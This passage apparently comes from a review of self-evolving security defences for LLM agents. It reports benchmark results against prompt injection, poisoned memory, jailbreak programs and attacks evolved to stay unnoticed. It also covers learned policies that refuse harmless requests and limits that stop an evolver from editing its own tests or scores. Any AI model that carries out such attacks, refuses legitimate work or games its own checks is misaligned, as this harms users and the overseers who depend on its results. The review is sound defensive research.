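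### Rules that fit only the test

An evolver can also learn to recognise the benchmark's attacks by their surface features. In the shop, it might block every receipt that contains a particular sentence, and an attacker could get past the block just by rewording that sentence.

EvoSafeHarness tries to prevent this with a reviewer, a language model that reads each proposed harness but never sees the test tasks. The reviewer looks for the easiest way around each rule, such as renaming a file or rephrasing an instruction. If the workaround would succeed, the evolver has to revise the harness before running it.

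Li and colleagues repeated three searches without the reviewer. The score is the success rate on ordinary tasks minus the attack success rate:

| Type of work | Search tasks, with reviewer | Search tasks, without | Held-out tasks, with reviewer | Held-out tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65 | 65 | 69.0 | 50.5 |
| Telecoms | 85 | 95 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| Files | 35 | 45 | 81.4 | 50.5 |

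Without the reviewer, search scores were as good or better, but held-out scores were 19.5 points lower on average. In telecoms, one privacy rule applied only to the two tools it listed, so the same action through another tool would not have been covered.

Each cell comes from a single search, so some of the difference could be luck. In finance, a separate audit found no such rules in either harness, so something else must explain the gap.

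The search also removed defences that weren't useful. In one telecoms run, a general safety policy stopped no attacks that the other checks missed, and it lowered success on ordinary tasks by ten points, so the evolver deleted it.

### Learning while the attacks arrive

HARD and EvoSafeHarness finish evolving before the final test. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, let the agent continue learning as attacks arrive:

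1. Before each task, a search program finds up to three relevant security policies and adds them to the prompt, along with any broader policies that cover them.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A judge reads the trace and decides whether the agent did something harmful. It doesn't see the benchmark's verdict.
4. If so, a model writes up to three new policies. Each one specifies when it applies, what to look for and how to respond.
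5. Another model merges near-duplicates and groups related policies under a more general one.

The judge is the same model as the agent, so it may miss the same problems as the agent. It still seems to detect a lot when it reads a whole trace after the run. In one test, it marked 96 of 1,424 runs as harmful, and the system turned these into 23 policies.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, the attack success rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 49.0% to 0.4%. Its task success rate stayed at 89.7% without attacks and rose from 44.4% to 87.9% under attack. Each attack counted towards the score before the system could learn from it.

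Le and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk the model into giving harmful help. The attacking programs revised their prompts based on the agent's replies. One of them, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 98.0% of harmful requests when the agent had no defence and 17.8% when it had the growing policy library. The success rate of another, X-Teaming, fell from 50.0% to 7.8%.

The policy library's advantage was smaller with Kimi K3, which is harder to jailbreak. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack succeeded 19.4% of the time without a defence, 12.2% with the best existing defence and 10.4% with the policy library.

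Le and colleagues tested whether continued learning matters by freezing the library after 100 harmful requests in an X-Teaming test on GLM-5.2. The attack success rate was 23.4% without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen library and 9.4% with a library that kept growing. So most of the benefit came from the early lessons, at least against this attacker.

### Producing new attacks during the search

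A search against a fixed set of attacks eventually runs out of failures to learn from, so *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolves the attacks as well.

The method first evolves harnesses on a benchmark. A model then rewrites attacks that a harness resisted while completing the user's task. The method keeps a rewritten attack only if it achieves its aim and the agent still completes the user's task, which selects the attacks a user is least likely to notice. Finally, the harnesses evolve again with the new attacks added to the tests.

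As in GEPA, the search chooses among candidates on a Pareto frontier. Here the candidates are harnesses, with separate scores for usefulness and security. A harness that loses too much usefulness can't become a parent for new harnesses, but the evolver can still read why it failed.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks sometimes require the agent to follow instructions from outside sources, the evolved harness cut the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini from 50.4% to 3.0%. The number of ordinary tasks the agent completed went from 27 to 28 out of 60. The harness also cut attack success for another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 32.1% to 0.9%. However, the search seems to have compared harnesses on the same benchmark, so these figures may be somewhat too favourable.

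The results were weaker on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers more kinds of risk. The attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, and the agent's helpfulness score fell from 54.8% to 48.3%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the new attacks helped by continuing the search with and without them. Both searches started from the same harnesses, and each produced 128 more. They found 37 and 38 sufficiently useful harnesses, but the search with the new attacks found substantially more that were also very secure. Finding those attacks required a separate search, so this approach probably took more computation in total.

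### Defences with their own vulnerabilities

The defensive code an evolver writes can itself be insecure. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with EVOLVE, a system that writes small programs to check whether an agent's planned actions are safe. When a similar risk recurs, EVOLVE retrieves an earlier program and combines it with a new one.

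With DeepSeek and GPT-4o, more than 20% of the newly written programs had vulnerabilities on average. EVOLVE has another model audit each program and send faulty ones back for repair. With DeepSeek, this reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 44.8% to 8.2% among those that checked coding tasks. A language model also counted the vulnerable programs, so the exact shares are uncertain.

EVOLVE's main results measure how well it classifies runs as safe or unsafe. Its F1 score, which balances missed dangers against false alarms, was between 0.86 and 0.92 on three benchmarks, and roughly one alarm in ten was false.

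The growing library contributed little to this. Without the component that retrieves and combines old programs, F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. It fell to 0.64 when EVOLVE had to choose from a fixed list of risks instead of identifying new ones.

Yang and colleagues also reworded 50 unsafe cases in four ways to disguise them, and EVOLVE still recognised at least 92% of them under three of the four rewordings. But the test included no safe cases, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

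### What the added security costs

These are the changes in attack success and in success on ordinary tasks, with no attack present unless stated otherwise:

| Method and test | Attack success | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HARD, poisoned memory | 63.9 → 13.9 | 88.1 → 95.0 |
| EvoSafeHarness, files | 57.4 → 16.3 | 85.3 → 76.0 |
| EvoSafeHarness, finance | 36.9 → 11.7 | 83.2 → 84.6 |
| EvoSafeHarness, telecoms | 42.6 → 2.0 | 80.7 → 78.6 |
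| EvoSafeHarness, AgentDojo | 27.4 → 0.0 | 71.5 → 82.8 |
| Self-Evolving Defense, AgentDojo | 49.0 → 0.4 | 89.7 → 89.7 |
| Self-Evolving Defense, AgentHarm | 42.6 → 6.2 | 67.3 → 63.1 |
| Evolution Under Fire, AgentDyn | 50.4 → 3.0 | 45.0 → 46.7 |
| Evolution Under Fire, Agent-SafetyBench | 82.6 → 62.0 | 54.8 → 48.3 (helpfulness) |

The methods used different models and judges, so the rows can't be used to rank them. But most of the methods greatly improved security, while usefulness fell by less than five points or not at all. The older handcrafted defence CaMeL also stopped every attack in Li and colleagues' AgentDojo test, but its agents completed only 41.0% of ordinary tasks.

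A defence can make an agent more useful. In one case that Li and colleagues examined, a user asked the agent to reorder a shirt. The undefended agent put the shirt in the basket and stopped to ask for confirmation, while the agent with the evolved harness completed the purchase, which the user had already authorised.

The drop was largest for work with files, where EvoSafeHarness lost nine points. A dangerous file operation can look much like a routine one, which makes it harder to block one and allow the other.

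False refusals can also increase as a defence learns. Le and colleagues took policies that their agent had learned from harmful requests and tested them on harmless requests in AgentHarm. Refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%. The success rate fell from 66.9% to 64.7% with the policies frozen, and was 63.1% when the agent kept learning. Some harmless tasks involved steps that looked suspicious, so the judge marked them as harmful and the agent wrote policies that blocked similar tasks.

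The choice of evolver seems to affect security more than task success, where Lin and colleagues found only small differences. When Li and colleagues tried four evolvers with the same agent, success on ordinary tasks stayed between 83% and 87%, but the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 5.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 17.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Each evolver ran only one search for each kind of work, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

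### Coding agents that repeat their mistakes

PRECEPT, by Guo and colleagues, addresses the risk that coding agents will write code with vulnerabilities someone could exploit later, rather than attacks on the agents themselves.

Guo and colleagues first tested whether agents learn from fixing such mistakes. They gave Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running on the model Qwen3.6, a task on which each had written working but insecure code. After seeing the failed security tests, the agents fixed the vulnerability 85.7% of the time. In a new session, the agents worked on other tasks where the same type of vulnerability was easy to introduce. They introduced it in 26.7% of runs, almost as often as agents that had never seen the first task (27.5%).

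The agents avoided the mistake more often while the fix was still in their session. On a variant of the same problem, the rate was 36.7% for agents without the earlier experience and 13.9% for agents that continued in the same session. But the agents that continued did no better on a different problem with the same type of vulnerability.

None of the agents saved a lesson without being asked. When Guo and colleagues asked for one, the agents wrote notes in 28 of 36 cases, and 13 of the 28 were about the particular functions or data fields in the original task.

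Published security advice didn't solve the problem either, unless it was specific enough:

| Advice in the prompt | Runs with the vulnerability |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line reminder about security | 25.3% |
| All 218 principles from a standard guide | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, restated for this kind of code | 16.7% |
| Advice written for this task | 6.9% |

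Advice for one task is of little use on the next, so PRECEPT aims for the level above it. It starts with published principles and rewrites them based on the agent's own failures:

1. The agent writes code for the training tasks, which come with functional and security tests.
2. For each failure, a model works out whether a principle was missing, unread, misapplied or too strict.
3. It drafts a change that says which kind of code the principle covers, what the code must do, and what it must still allow. The draft can't mention details of the training task.
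4. The agent runs again with and without the change. PRECEPT keeps the change only if it makes the code more secure and the share of working code stays above a fixed minimum.

On new coding problems, 97.1% to 98.5% of the agents' working code was secure, compared with 79.7% to 81.9% before. The best competing method reached 87.7%. The agents produced working code at least as often as before, so the gain didn't come from programs that reject valid input.

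In the test, the rate of repeated mistakes fell from 26.7% to 11.5%. It was 15.0% for agents that wrote their own notes when asked, so simply asking for notes provides much of the benefit.

PRECEPT has a clearer measure of success than the other methods in this section, because tests check whether the code works and resists known attacks. It can't learn from a vulnerability that no test covers.

### Do the defences pass the same tests?

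The evidence for these defences has some of the same weaknesses as the evidence for task performance, and attackers make those weaknesses more serious.

Most of the held-out tests use new examples of a familiar type of attack. HARD's four results come from four separately evolved defences, so they don't show whether a defence that learned from poisoned memories would stop a poisoned skill. Le and colleagues start with an empty library on each benchmark and warn that their method may be less effective against attacks unlike those it has seen.

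The best evidence of transfer comes from EvoSafeHarness. Li and colleagues evolved a harness on AgentDojo, then ran it unchanged on AgentDyn, which has different apps and longer tasks. No attacks succeeded, compared with 12.8% without a defence, and the agents completed 75.0% of ordinary tasks. Both benchmarks test indirect prompt injection, so the result is better evidence of transfer to new apps and tasks than to new types of attack.

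Several teams tested defences against attackers who adapt, which many earlier studies did not, but most of these attackers were malicious users. Against one that kept rewriting its request, HARD lowered the attack success rate only from 36.1% to 26.5%, while the best handcrafted defence lowered it to 30.1%. If this test used the same 83 tasks as the fixed attacks, the two defences differ by three tasks.

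Li and colleagues tested an attacker closer to the one in the receipt example. The attacker added text to what the agent read and revised that text after each attempt. The success rate rose from 10.7% with the original attacks to 17.9% after 16 attempts. The test was probably small, since these percentages match three and five successes out of 28. A real attacker might also make far more attempts.

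Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such persistence can succeed. On AgentDyn, their search found 82 attacks that, without disrupting the user's task, beat a harness which had resisted the original attack. Of these, 43 also worked against all four other harnesses they tried. A developer would therefore want to test the final harness with a new search as well as the attacks used to train it.

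Budgets are hard to match when one defence comes from a search and the other from an engineer. EvoSafeHarness ran a separate search for each of its 15 combinations of model and work, but used the same handcrafted defences for all of them. An engineer who could adjust those defences for each combination might close some of the gap. Wang and colleagues' comparison is fairer because both searches evolved the same number of harnesses, but it tests only the value of new attacks.

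It would also help to know how much an evolver could improve security without reading any attack traces. Mitra and Saluja ran a test of this kind for task performance, and Le and colleagues' results partly answer the question for security. Showing the agent raw records of earlier attacks cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success from 98.0% to 42.3%. Turning the records into policies lowered it to 28.1%, and organising the policies to 17.8%. The records therefore account for most of the gain, but the tests don't show how much general security advice would have helped.

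All of these results come from the teams that developed the methods, and the same defence can perform very differently when another team runs it. On AgentDyn, attacks on agents with Progent succeeded 2.9% of the time in Li and colleagues' tests. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the rate was 11.8% with GPT-4o-mini and 91.1% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was far worse than with no defence. The teams used different models, but they also adapted Progent differently, and a new defence could look much better only because the defences it was compared with didn't run properly.

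Several methods also protect the defence from its own evolver by restricting what the evolver can change. In Evolution Under Fire, the evolver can edit only the harness, not the tests, the attacks' success criteria or the recorded results. EvoSafeHarness rejects candidates that alter fixed components. PRECEPT allows only certain kinds of edit and accepts them based on test results, not a model's assessment.

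These restrictions prevent an evolver from changing its own score, but an attacker can still influence what it learns. The evolvers in HARD read traces that contain the attacker's words, and the exception for "authorised audits" shows how an attacker's cover story can come to resemble a legitimate rule. PRECEPT assumes that nobody has tampered with its tasks, tests or feedback. An attacker who got ordinary refunds marked as harmful could make a learning defence refuse them, without stealing any money.

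If the shop's refund limit is in the kernel, it will still apply even if an attacker persuades the evolver to weaken everything else.
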